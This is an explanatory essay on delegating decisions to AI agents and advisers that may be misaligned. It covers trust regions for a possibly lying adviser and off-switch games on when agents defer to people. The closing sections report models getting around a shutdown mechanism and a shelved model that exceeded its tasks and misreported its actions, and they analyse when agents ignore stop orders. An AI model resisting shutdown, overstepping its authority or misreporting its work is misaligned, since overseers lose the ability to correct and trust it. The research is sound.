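A delegate with different values can also change how other people behave, as Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose a seller would accept anything above $200,000 for a house, and the buyer would pay up to $300,000. If the seller delegates the sale to an agent who is known to refuse anything below $280,000, the buyer's best option is to pay $280,000. An agent with the seller's values would not have this effect, because the buyer could expect that agent to accept less.

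This works only if the buyer knows what the agent is like and the seller cannot take the decision back. It can also fail if the buyer does the same. If the buyer's agent refuses to pay more than $220,000, there is no sale, although both sides would have gained from one.

Kenneth Rogoff applied a similar idea to central banks in 1985. A central banker who shares the public's wish for higher employment is tempted to create surprise inflation. People expect this and set wages accordingly, so inflation rises but employment doesn't. A banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does is less tempted, so both expected and actual inflation are lower. But she should not dislike it too much, because she would do too little for employment after an economic shock.

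### When everyone has a perfect delegate

If several people each pick the delegate who is best for them, the results can be bad for all of them. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies groups of people who each delegate fully to their own AI agent. In its introductory example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a beach road, worth 2. If both take the same road, congestion reduces the value by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road.

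Suppose each car has exactly the same goals as its passenger. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each. If they took different roads, they would get 4 on average.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that a group can lose almost everything at stake even if every delegate shares its decision-maker's values and always makes the best response to the others. For example, suppose two companies' delegates each choose whether to share data. Each company gets 100 if both share and 1 if neither does. If only one shares, its company gets 0 and the other gets 101. A delegate gains 1 for its company by withholding, whatever the other does, so both withhold and each company gets 1 instead of 100.

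Sourbut and colleagues also prove that this can happen when the delegates' interests are almost identical. In the traveller's dilemma, for example, two delegates each name a whole number from 2 to 1,000, and both sides receive the lower number. If the numbers differ, the side whose delegate named the lower one gets 2 more and the other side gets 2 less. Both sides want high numbers, but each delegate gains by naming one less than the other. The only equilibrium is for both to name 2.

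So the delegates have to be able to cooperate, for instance through binding agreements. Even then, the outcome may not maximise the total welfare of the people they represent. If one delegate's utility scale overstates how much is at stake for the person it represents, the group's choices will favour that person. Sourbut and colleagues derive an upper limit on the total welfare loss that depends on how far each delegate's values are from those of the person it represents, how often the delegates make mistakes, how badly they cooperate, and how unevenly they weigh the people they represent.

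They also generated random games with about ten outcomes. In these, better alignment between people and their delegates raised people's payoffs more than better capabilities did. They attribute this to how easy it is to coordinate in small games, so the result may not hold for large numbers of agents.

Slightly less loyal delegates would solve the two companies' problem. If each delegate gave the other company's payoff 2% of the weight it gave its own company's, both delegates would share, and each company would get 100. But each company would still be tempted to appoint a fully loyal delegate, because it would then get 101 if the other did not do the same. The companies would need to agree on which delegates to appoint and have a way to check that both had kept the agreement.

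## What if the adviser's values are unknown?

A patient who knows that his doctor always wants a dose 0.05 too high can allow for it, but he can't if he doesn't know what she wants.

Suppose an investor receives a proposal that is equally likely to be good or bad. Accepting a good proposal is worth 1 to him, accepting a bad one is worth −1, and declining is worth 0. An adviser knows which it is. With probability *p* she shares his values and tells him the truth. Otherwise she recommends bad proposals and warns him against good ones.

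If he follows her advice, an aligned adviser earns him 0.5 on average, because he accepts the good half of the proposals. A misaligned one costs him 0.5, because he accepts the bad half. His expected payoff is

0.5*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.5

Without her he gets 0 on average, so following her pays only if *p* is above one half.

If *p* were 0.3 and a misaligned adviser always lied, he could gain by doing the opposite of what she says. But a misaligned adviser who expected him to do this would tell the truth two times in seven. Her advice would then be right half the time overall (0.3 + 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.5), and he would learn nothing from it.

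The threshold is higher when the stakes are uneven. If accepting a bad proposal loses the decision-maker 3 instead of 1, following a misaligned adviser loses him 1.5 on average, and he should follow the advice only if *p* is above 0.75. In general, let *G* be the gain from accepting the good proposals and *L* the loss from accepting the bad ones, each averaged over all proposals, good and bad. Dworczak and Smolin prove that a decision-maker with two possible actions and no information of his own should follow all the advice if *p* is above max(*G*, *L*)/(*G* + *L*), and ignore all of it if *p* is below that. This threshold is never less than one half.

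### Which reports to trust

A decision-maker with more than two options, or with some information of her own, can also trust an adviser partly. In Dworczak and Smolin's general model, the adviser reports how likely each possible state of the world is. An aligned adviser reports honestly and a misaligned one can report anything. The decision-maker knows the alignment probability *p* and chooses the rule for using reports that maximises

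*p* × (average payoff if the reports are honest) + (1 − *p*) × (worst-case payoff)

The worst-case payoff is the lowest average payoff that any pattern of false reports could produce under that rule.

The decision-maker's best rule provably always amounts to choosing a "trust region", a set of reports that she takes at face value. If a report falls outside it, she acts on the trusted report that would serve her best if the original one were true. A larger region lets her use more of what an aligned adviser knows, but also lets a misaligned one push her further from the truth.

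In their main example, a doctor decides whether a patient needs further tests, and her adviser is an AI system that has analysed an X-ray. Half of such patients are sick. The doctor's interview gives her one estimate of the chance that this patient is sick, the X-ray gives the AI another, and each estimate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The doctor wants to test the sick patients and send the healthy ones home, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If *p* is above one half, the lower edge of the trust region is

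(√((1 − *p*)(1 + 2*p*)) − (1 − *p*)) / 2*p*

and the upper edge is 1 minus that. The table gives the share of correct decisions she can count on if a misaligned AI does its worst.

| Alignment probability | Reports taken at face value | Correct decisions with this trust region | Correct decisions if she trusts every report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 or less | None | 75.0% | 54.2% or less |
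| 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 75.3% | 60.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.36 to 0.64 | 76.7% | 68.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 79.7% | 77.5% |
| 1 | All | 83.3% | 83.3% |

On her own, the decision-maker would be right 75% of the time. If the AI has a 0.75 probability of being aligned, trusting all of its advice would make her worse off than having no AI, while using the trust region would make her slightly better off.

Suppose the AI reports a 99% chance of illness and her own estimate is 20%. If she takes the report at face value, the combined estimate is 96%, and she orders the tests. With an alignment probability of 0.75, she treats the 99% as 64%, which combines with her 20% to give 31%, so she doesn't order them. She orders tests only if her own estimate is at least 36%, however extreme the report is.

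If missing a sick patient is worse than testing a healthy one, the trust region moves up. She then believes more of the high reports and is more sceptical of the low ones, because a low report could lead her to send a sick patient home.

Dworczak and Smolin suggest that organisations write such rules down in advance. An extreme recommendation could trigger a second reading or a human sign-off instead of taking effect directly. They note that hospitals already use imaging AI mostly as a second reader or to decide which scans are urgent. This fits the model, although hospitals would have reason to do the same if the AI were merely inaccurate.

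### Why the doctor needs no promise

Acting on 64% is the best thing the doctor can do after hearing a higher figure from an AI that may be hostile. She therefore doesn't need to promise anything, unlike a decision-maker who delegates to someone with a known bias.

To see why, imagine 1,000 hospitals, each with one patient and its own AI system. Of these systems, 750 are aligned, and about 270 of them honestly report a chance of illness above 0.64. Their reports average 0.82. The other 250 systems are misaligned. In about 125 of those hospitals the X-ray suggests that the patient is healthy, with an average chance of illness of 0.25, so the system does the most damage by reporting a high figure. That makes 395 high reports, and the average chance of illness behind them is

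(270 × 0.82 + 125 × 0.25) / 395 ≈ 0.64

A doctor who hears a high report and works out how far to trust it therefore arrives at 0.64 herself. For this to hold for each high report separately, the misaligned systems must report 0.99 more often than 0.65. If they rarely reported 0.99, doctors could safely believe it.

Only aligned systems send reports inside the trust region, because a misaligned system can do more harm with an extreme report. The doctor can therefore believe these moderate reports.

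The doctor should also keep her own findings from the AI, because a misaligned system could use them to work out which lie would change her decision. An aligned system's honest report is just as useful to her if it hasn't seen her findings, since she combines its estimate with her own.

### Why the threshold can be far below one half

Now suppose the investor has to pick one of ten boxes. One contains a prize worth 1, the others are empty, and the adviser knows which is which. If the investor guesses, he wins one time in ten. If the adviser is aligned with probability 0.2 and he follows her advice, he wins at least two times in ten, although she is probably misaligned. A lie does him little harm because he would probably have picked an empty box anyway. With only two boxes, he would win half the time by guessing, so following her advice could leave him worse off.

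A misaligned adviser can make the advice worthless only if how often each box is named doesn't depend on where the prize is. When box 1 has the prize, the investor hears "box 1" at least a fraction *p* of the time, because the aligned adviser names it. He would therefore have to hear it at least that often when the prize is somewhere else. The same is true of the other nine boxes, so the ten fractions add up to at least 10*p*. They cannot add up to more than 1, so this is impossible once *p* is above one tenth.

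With two states, the same argument gives a threshold of one half. With *N* states, Dworczak and Smolin prove that the threshold is between 1/*N* and one half, depending on what the adviser knows. Above the threshold, the advice has some value for any decision-maker who would benefit from even small amounts of information.

But having many states does not guarantee a low threshold. In another of the paper's examples, the threshold stays at one half however many states there are, because for every belief the adviser might hold, there is an equally likely one in the opposite direction that a misaligned adviser can report instead.

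The decision-maker also needs enough options. If the investor can only accept or decline and has no information of his own, the threshold cannot fall below one half. The low threshold in the box example also depends on the wrong boxes being harmless. If one of them held a bomb, a misaligned adviser would name that box, and simply following her advice could be much worse than guessing. So not every complicated problem is safe to hand to an adviser who is probably misaligned.

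### Limiting what the AI sees and how many people it treats

So far, the decision-maker has made the final decision herself. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) ask what she can do if an AI system makes the decisions and she doesn't know whether it is aligned with her.

Suppose a hospital director has a risky treatment that is worth 1 for each patient it helps and −1 for each patient it harms. She knows what share of each group of patients would benefit, but not which patients. She lets an AI choose whom to treat, with two safeguards. She fixes the number of patients it must treat in each group, which she can check by counting. She also limits how much the data it sees can reveal about who would benefit.

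She then considers two outcomes. In the best case, the AI is aligned and the data are as useful as her limits allow. In the worst case, the AI is misaligned and the data are as useful as possible for doing harm. Fudenberg and Liang assume that she maximises a weighted average of the payoffs in these two cases.

In one of their examples, four in nine patients in a group would benefit, which is 400 patients if the group has 900. The director puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case and 3/8 on the best.

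| Design | Patients treated | Best case | Worst case | Weighted average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI sees everything | 400 | 400 | −400 | −100 |
| AI sees limited data | 150 | 150 | −50 | 25 |

If the AI sees everything, an aligned one treats exactly the 400 patients who would benefit, and a misaligned one treats 400 of the 500 who would be harmed. Treating fewer patients doesn't improve this trade-off, because the possible loss still equals the possible gain. With 100 treated, for example, the best case is 100 and the worst case is −100. She should therefore use the AI only if she puts less than half the weight on the worst case.

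The last design improves the trade-off because the AI can never use the data to identify patients whose chance of benefiting is below one third. An aligned AI might still find 150 patients who are certain to benefit, leaving 750 who each have a one-in-three chance. A misaligned AI has to pick its 150 from those 750, and on average 50 of the patients it picks will benefit.

The director lets the AI see data that identify patients who will certainly benefit, but not data that identify those who will certainly be harmed. A misaligned AI could use the first kind of data to pass over the best candidates, but the patients it picked instead would still have at least a one-in-three chance of benefiting.

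If *s* is the share of a group who would benefit and *w* is the weight on the worst case, the best lower limit on a patient's chance is

1 − √((1 − *s*)/(2*w*))

This gives one third in the example. It applies only when fewer than half of a group would benefit and *w* is intermediate. In this group, the director should not limit the data if *w* is below about 0.28, and should do without the AI if *w* is 0.9 or more. In groups where most patients would benefit, the limit is reversed, so the AI may see data that identify patients the treatment would certainly harm, since its job is to choose whom to leave out.

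The director is supposed to know how informative the data can be without knowing what they show about patients. Fudenberg and Liang let her choose the limits freely and leave open how to derive them from real data. Their result therefore helps her decide what kind of data to look for more than it helps her find data with the right limit.

### Why delegation starts with the most uncertain groups

Fudenberg and Liang's larger example has three age groups. The last two columns follow from their formulas.

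| Age | Would benefit | Without the AI | Most the best case can gain per unit lost in the worst case | Use the AI if the weight on the worst case is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–39 | 4/9 | Treat nobody | 9 | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | Treat everybody | 2.5 | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | Treat nobody | 1.25 | 0.56 |

A director who gives the worst case only a little more weight than the best case uses the AI for everyone. As she becomes more cautious, she stops using it first for the oldest group, then for the middle group, and last for the youngest, where the share who would benefit is closest to one half.

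This is because no limit on the data can raise every patient's chance above the group's average. Among the over-75s, even the strictest useful limit lets a misaligned AI treat patients whose chance is about 0.1, with an average loss of about 0.8 per patient (0.9 − 0.1). Among the youngest, the strictest limit keeps every patient's chance near 4/9, so a misaligned AI causes a loss of only about 0.11 per patient treated. An aligned AI can gain up to 1 per patient treated in either group.

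In the middle group, leaving out a patient who would be harmed gains 1. With the strictest limit, leaving out the wrong patient loses about 0.4, the average value of treating a patient there.

If benefit and harm differ in size, treating and not treating are no longer equally good at a share of one half. The order of the groups then depends on how far each group's share is from the new break-even share, relative to how far the AI's data could move a patient's chance in the useful direction.

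This advice differs from the common instinct to automate the clearest cases first. That instinct makes sense when the director is worried about ordinary mistakes, because an AI seldom gets an easy case wrong by accident. But if the AI might be hostile, she has the most to lose in the clear cases, and she already knows what to do in them without its help.

### What the two models assume

| | Dworczak and Smolin | Fudenberg and Liang |
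| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI's role | Reports probabilities | Chooses whom to treat |
| Who makes the final choice | The decision-maker, using her own information too | The AI, within limits |
| What the decision-maker knows about the AI's information | How often an honest AI would make each report | Only how informative its data can be |
| What she can check | Nothing about a report's truth | How many people the AI treats in each group |
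| Weight on the worst case | The probability that the AI is misaligned | How cautious she chooses to be |

The last row matters most for interpreting the results. The director's 5/8 covers both her worry about the AI and her worry about the data, since the best case assumes that both turn out well. It is therefore not a 62.5% probability of misalignment. If the AI were certainly aligned but the data were useless, it would still have to treat 150 patients and could do no better than pick them at random, which loses about 17 on average. So the director can't choose the weight from an estimate of alignment alone.

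Dworczak and Smolin compare their model with an earlier version, Fudenberg and Liang's *Friend or Foe* (2025), in which the director did not fix the number treated. The AI told her how patients' characteristics related to their need for treatment, and she treated accordingly. Suppose 40 of 100 patients need treatment, and all 40 share a characteristic that the other 60 lack. A misaligned AI could claim that the 40 who need treatment are all among those without it. That matches the total she knows, so she would treat all 60 and harm them all. If she fixes the number treated at 40, the AI can harm at most 40.

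### Is it too pessimistic to assume hostility?

Most misaligned advisers are not trying to do as much harm as possible. Suppose the investor's adviser, when misaligned, earns a commission and recommends every proposal. Because good and bad proposals are equally common, he breaks even on average if he follows her when she is misaligned. Following an adviser who may be of either kind is therefore worth 0.5*p*, which is positive however small *p* is. With *p* = 0.4, he would ignore her under the worst-case rule and give up 0.2 on average.

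Dworczak and Smolin reply that users of an opaque system may be unable to tell whether a recommendation is noisy, biased or actively harmful. Their rule gives the decision-maker the highest payoff she can guarantee without assuming anything about the form of misalignment. If the adviser is less than hostile, she gets at least that much. They call their conclusion cautiously optimistic because even an often hostile adviser can be useful to a person who keeps the final decision.

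This is a good reply when one bad decision could be disastrous and nobody understands how the system might fail, but it is less convincing when the decision-maker knows something about the likely failures. Herrmann and colleagues, by contrast, average over the values a delegate might have. If the investor thinks that the adviser is aligned with probability *p*, hostile with probability *h* and otherwise interested only in a commission, following her advice is worth 0.5(*p* − *h*). He should listen if she is more likely to be aligned than hostile, which is a much weaker condition than *p* > 0.5. But he then has to estimate *h* as well, and if he underestimates it, he loses the protection of the worst-case rule.

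An adviser can also share some of the decision-maker's values. Fudenberg and Liang leave this case open, but suggest modelling an AI that cares partly about the designer's payoff and partly about something else, to see whether the trade-off between best and worst case changes.

### Where could the alignment probability come from?

Dworczak and Smolin take the alignment probability as given, but developers and users have to estimate it. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model planned for October after internal tests in which the model exceeded its authorised tasks and sometimes misreported its actions.

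The most obvious evidence of the adviser's values is her track record. If the investor learns how each accepted proposal turned out, one bad recommendation shows that she is misaligned, because an aligned adviser in his example is never wrong. Real advisers make honest mistakes, so he would take longer to find out. A misaligned adviser who plans ahead could also give good advice on ten proposals worth 1 each and then lie about the next one, which is worth 100. Until then, her record would look the same as an aligned adviser's.

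Fudenberg and Liang note that delegating to an AI early reveals something about its alignment but also exposes people to harm before anyone knows whether it is aligned. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) show in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* that testing before deployment can help a decision-maker screen out misaligned delegates.

None of these sources gives an exact figure, so it helps to know which errors matter most. Suppose the doctor in the X-ray example believes there is a 0.9 probability that the AI is aligned, and takes reports from 0.24 to 0.76 at face value. If the true probability is 0.6, she can count on being right only 71.5% of the time, which is worse than ignoring the AI. If she instead assumes 0.6 when the true probability is 0.9, she can count on being right 76.8% of the time. This is about 3 percentage points less than with the correct probability, but still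 better than working alone.

A doctor who knows only that the probability is between 0.6 and 0.9 should therefore use 0.6 if she wants to be sure the AI doesn't make her worse off. If she uses 0.9, she will trust a range of reports that helps her only if the true probability is above about 0.73.

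## Should a delegate defer to a decision-maker who makes mistakes?

So far, the decision-maker has chosen how far to trust someone else. But a capable AI agent may be able to act whether or not its user agrees, so it also matters when the agent would leave the decision to her.

An AI agent manages a company's files and could delete an old folder. It has the same goals as the employee in charge, but it doesn't know whether she still has a use for the folder. Deleting it is worth 3 to her if she doesn't and −2 if she does, and the agent puts the chance that she doesn't at 0.6. It can delete the folder, leave it alone (worth 0), or ask her and do as she says.

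*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies this choice. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off. Acting at once represents any way of avoiding human control, including disabling the off switch. A robot with almost any goal seems to have a reason to avoid control, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

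### Why an uncertain agent gains from asking

If the agent deletes the folder without asking, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.0. If it asks and the employee always chooses correctly, she approves the deletion only when it is worth 3, so the expected payoff is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.

This holds for any action, by the value-of-information argument, with the human's answer as the free evidence. If *U* is what the action is worth to the human, acting yields E[*U*] on average, stopping yields 0, and deferring to a human who always chooses correctly yields E[max(*U*, 0)], which is at least as large as either. Deferring is strictly better if the agent thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. Its advantage over acting is the expected loss that the human prevents, here 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. If the agent were 99% sure that she had no use for the folder, the advantage would be only 0.02.

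The proof that a robot should defer to a human requires the human's decision to depend on what the action is worth to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that treats being switched off as a random event with a fixed probability, like a lightning strike, never does better by waiting for her decision than by choosing the better of its other two options, acting immediately or switching itself off.

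### How accurate must the human be?

Now suppose the employee chooses correctly with probability *q*, whether or not she has a use for the folder. Deferring then yields

0.6 × 3 × *q* − 0.4 × 2 × (1 − *q*) = 2.6*q* − 0.8

*q* must be above about 0.69 for this to be more than the 1.0 from acting. The more confident the agent is, the more accurate the decision-maker has to be.

| Agent's probability that the action is good | Acting | Deferring if she is always right | Accuracy she needs |
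| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 2.50 | 2.70 | 0.93 |
| 0.99 | 2.95 | 2.97 | 0.993 |

An agent that is certain of what it should do should defer only to someone who never makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler would be a poor judge of any problem, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

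The same threshold determines when the agent would accept a refusal. If *q* is above 0.69 and the employee says "stop", the agent now expects the deletion to do more harm than good. If *q* is lower, it would still expect a benefit, so it might ask for her opinion but not defer to it, and delete the folder anyway.

Real people don't make mistakes at a fixed rate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human errs more often when little is at stake. If the agent's estimate of *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², its gain from deferring is

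*σ*² E[π′(*U*)] − |*μ*| Pr(override)

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*, π′ is its slope, and an override is any decision against the agent's best guess. The second term is what the agent would lose if overrides came at random. The first term offsets this loss and is larger when the agent is less sure and when the human's decisions follow *U* more closely.

It also matters which mistakes she makes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, let her accuracy differ between good and bad actions. Deferring then yields

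P(good) × P(she allows it if good) × average gain − P(bad) × P(she allows it if bad) × average loss

The theorem's statement misprints the last probability, but the proof has it right. Suppose one employee approves every good deletion but stops only a quarter of the bad ones, while another stops every bad deletion but approves only half of the good ones. Both are right 70% of the time, but deferring to the first yields 1.2 and to the second 0.9, so the agent should ask the first and not the second.

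Wängberg and colleagues bring human error into game theory by treating a mistaken human as a rational player whose values are sometimes reversed. With only two options, the wrong choice is also the worst one, which is why the 0.69 comes from the same formula as the threshold for following an adviser who may be hostile. But when there are more options, someone who misses the best one rarely picks the worst.

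### An agent that wants something else

All of this assumes that the agent wants what the employee wants. Suppose instead that it gains 1 whenever the deletion goes ahead and nothing otherwise. It gets 1 by acting. If it defers, it gets 1 only if she approves, which happens with probability

0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*

This is at most 0.6, so the agent never defers to the employee, however accurate she is. Training her to judge better would make an agent that shares her values more willing to ask her, but it would not affect this agent.

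When the agent and the employee share only some values, whether the agent defers depends on both how often she is right and how far its values differ from hers. Suppose the agent cares about her payoff but also gets an extra 1 when the deletion goes ahead, so that a good deletion is worth 4 to it and a bad one −1. It then defers only if she is right at least 86% of the time. If the extra is 2 or more, the agent loses nothing from a bad deletion and has no reason to ask.

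### Why designers can't just add uncertainty

A designer could make an agent as uncertain as possible so that it defers, but the agent would not be very useful, because it wouldn't know which plan to propose.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that gets a noisy signal of each customer's preferences. The designer can make the robot treat the signal as less reliable than it is, which strengthens its incentive to defer. But the robot is most useful to customers, on average, when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from, so it may be harder to get this kind of deference from AI systems that make complicated decisions.

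### Obedience and value

In the off-switch game, the human decides once. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a human who gives a robot a series of orders, some of them mistaken. The robot doesn't know what she values, but it can learn from her orders and can disobey them.

For example, suppose a customer always prefers the same drink, either coffee or tea, but presses the wrong button 20% of the time. A robot that brings the drink she has ordered most often so far does better than one that follows each order.

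| Orders so far | Brings the right drink | Follows the latest order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 100% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% |
| 9 | 98% | 80% |

An obedient robot would stay at 80%. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model of the human, which makes the best use of her orders, never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one. It does better unless she always gives the best order. In the long run, it follows only the orders that are best for her. The more mistakes she makes, the more it can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

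A robot with the wrong model of her can lose this advantage. The effect of misjudging how often she makes mistakes depends on how the robot learns. The drinks robot only counts orders, so it behaves the same whether it thinks she is right 60% or 90% of the time. Milli and colleagues prove a similar result for robots that pick the preferences under which her orders are most likely.

A robot that also uses prior beliefs would do best if its model were correct, but it is more vulnerable to errors in the model. Suppose the robot initially thinks there is a 90% chance that a customer prefers coffee to tea, and she orders tea twice. If it knows that she orders the drink she prefers 80% of the time, it concludes that she probably prefers tea. If it wrongly thinks she does so only 60% of the time, it still considers her four times as likely to prefer coffee, and brings coffee.

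Milli and colleagues also simulated robots that were wrong about which things the human might care about. The robots had ten possible actions at each step, and in the basic version the human cared about ten features of each action. Robots that ignored some of these features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots that also considered irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than blindly obedient ones. In the drinks example, the customer might switch to tea when she has a cold. A robot that doesn't account for colds would treat her tea orders as mistakes and keep bringing coffee.

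As a safeguard, Milli and colleagues had a robot obey the first ten orders while checking, for each order separately, whether some set of preferences could explain it. If the robot often found no explanation, its model was probably missing a relevant feature, so it kept obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

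They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience. The simulations support this for robots that overlook something people care about, a flaw that is hard to rule out in practice. The simulations are weaker evidence about people who make systematic mistakes, because the simulated human's mistakes were random.

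### When both sides have private information

The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an AI agent has some code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the agent knows whether the code is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows what running the code is worth to both.

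| User's system | Old code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks, the user approves only if she has version 2.0, and they get 1 on average. If the agent instead runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, they get 1.75 on average. So even when the two have identical values and the user never reasons badly, the agent should sometimes act without asking.

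Because the agent asks only about modern code, the user learns from the question what she is approving. If the agent could tell her which code it had, it could ask every time and they would get 2. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that if one party knows everything relevant that the other knows, that party can make every decision without loss.

Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the agent ask less. Garber and colleagues show this in an example with three equally likely versions of the system and two equally likely types of code.

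| User's system | Code A | Code B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of the version, the agent should always ask. She then approves only on version 2.0, and their average payoff is 1. If she sees the full number, the agent should run code A without asking and ask only about code B. She then refuses B only on version 1.0, which raises their average payoff to 1.33. The extra digit lets her avoid the crash worth −5, but only if she knows that the code is B, which she can infer because the agent doesn't ask about A.

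Limited communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct games in which letting the agent send one more possible message changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring. The two parties never do worse with more information or more messages, provided the human takes into account what the agent's question implies. If she doesn't, giving her more information can lower their payoff, so the agent has a reason to keep her less informed.

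How often an agent defers is therefore a poor measure of how well it serves a decision-maker whose values it shares. If its values are in doubt, however, the decision-maker also loses a chance to stop it each time it acts without asking.

### When asking is a burden or options are hard to compare

Asking takes up people's time. Suppose the employee always chooses correctly but each question takes 0.1 off her payoff. If the agent is 60% sure that deleting the folder is good, it should still ask, because the gain of 0.8 from her answer exceeds 0.1. If it is 99% sure, it should not ask, because the gain is only 0.02. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, prove that an agent with no uncertainty never defers if asking reduces the payoff, even to a perfectly rational human. They advise people who want to keep the off switch not to penalise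 an AI system for asking.

In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the human first tells the AI which option she prefers in each of several pairs, making some mistakes, and the AI learns her values from these answers. They ran 1,000 simulations with 30 comparisons each. An AI that kept only its single best estimate of her values never deferred. Three other AIs, which tracked their uncertainty with different degrees of precision, sometimes deferred and differed little from one another. They conclude that designers should not have an AI learn people's values with a method that gives no measure of uncertainty.

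People can also seem to make mistakes when they don't. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider someone with several values that she can't reduce to one scale. For example, an employee who cares about both privacy and convenience might choose a private system over a convenient one on Monday, then reverse her choice on Tuesday because she gives privacy slightly less weight. An AI that assumes she has a single fixed scale would interpret the reversal as an error, and so have less reason to defer to her.

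Their remedy is to let people answer that they can't compare two options. They prove that, when the human is rational, no other choice is then better than deferring to her by all of her values at once. This removes a bad reason for overruling her, but the guarantee is weak because acting without her may meet the same standard.

### Does an AI agent have to value learning?

The proof that deferring is beneficial assumes that the human's answer is useful evidence. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons an AI agent might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences.

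The first objection matters because the argument relies on Good's theorem, which does not hold for some agents, such as those with imprecise probabilities. A designer who wants to rely on the off-switch argument therefore has to check both the agent's goals and how it makes decisions.

On the second objection, the folder example shows that the employee's accuracy protects her only if the agent knows about it. If she is right 95% of the time but the agent thinks she is right only 65% of the time, it deletes the folder without asking. Given her true accuracy, it gives up 0.67 on average.

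Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot in their game can learn what the human wants only from her decision about the switch. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide for itself.

### Should an agent defer even when it expects to be right?

Suppose the agent is 90% sure that deleting the folder is good, and the employee is right 85% of the time. By the agent's estimates, the expected value is 2.50 if it acts and 2.27 if it defers, so it should act. But the agent may be wrong about its own accuracy, or about whether it shares the employee's values.

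Suppose 100 agents are each 90% sure that the action they favour is good. Training worked for 80 of them, and their favoured actions are good 90% of the time. The other 20 learned a distorted version of what people want, and their favoured actions are good only 10% of the time. The employee is equally accurate with all 100.

| | Acts | Defers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound agent | 2.50 | 2.27 |
| Flawed agent | −1.50 | −0.02 |
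| Average of all 100 | 1.70 | 1.81 |

If people can't tell sound agents from flawed ones, they do better when every agent defers, as long as more than about 14% of the agents are flawed. A sound agent does slightly worse when it defers, but a flawed one does much less harm.

Sound and flawed agents might object with equal confidence that they should not have to defer because of other agents' flaws. An agent that accounted for this would lower its estimate from 90% to 74%, the group average, and would then defer by its own calculation. A fixed disposition to defer is therefore most useful for agents that can't be relied on to make this correction, for instance because the fault that distorted their values also distorts how they judge their own reliability.

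There are also good arguments against such a disposition:

- The employee has to be accurate enough. With these 100 agents, deferring is better only if she is right more than 81% of the time.
- She has to catch the flawed agents' mistakes in particular. If flawed agents describe their plans so persuasively that she is right about them only half the time, the average from deferring falls to 1.66, and it would be better to let all the agents act.
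- Stopping has to be safe. The off-switch game gives it a value of 0, but an agent that is steering a car or treating an unconscious patient can do great harm by stopping or by waiting for an answer.

The second of these seems the most serious for very capable systems, because they may be the ones that people find hardest to check.

An agent has more reason to defer to an order to stop than to orders in general. If it wrongly obeys an order to stop, people usually lose only what the action would have achieved. If it obeys every order, a mistaken or malicious user can direct it to do harm.

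But an agent that is confident enough may calculate that it should ignore even an order to stop. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems which suggest that agents that meet some seemingly innocuous conditions will often try to prevent their shutdown button from being pressed, or to cause it to be pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes got around a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, even though the system prompt is supposed to take priority over what users write.

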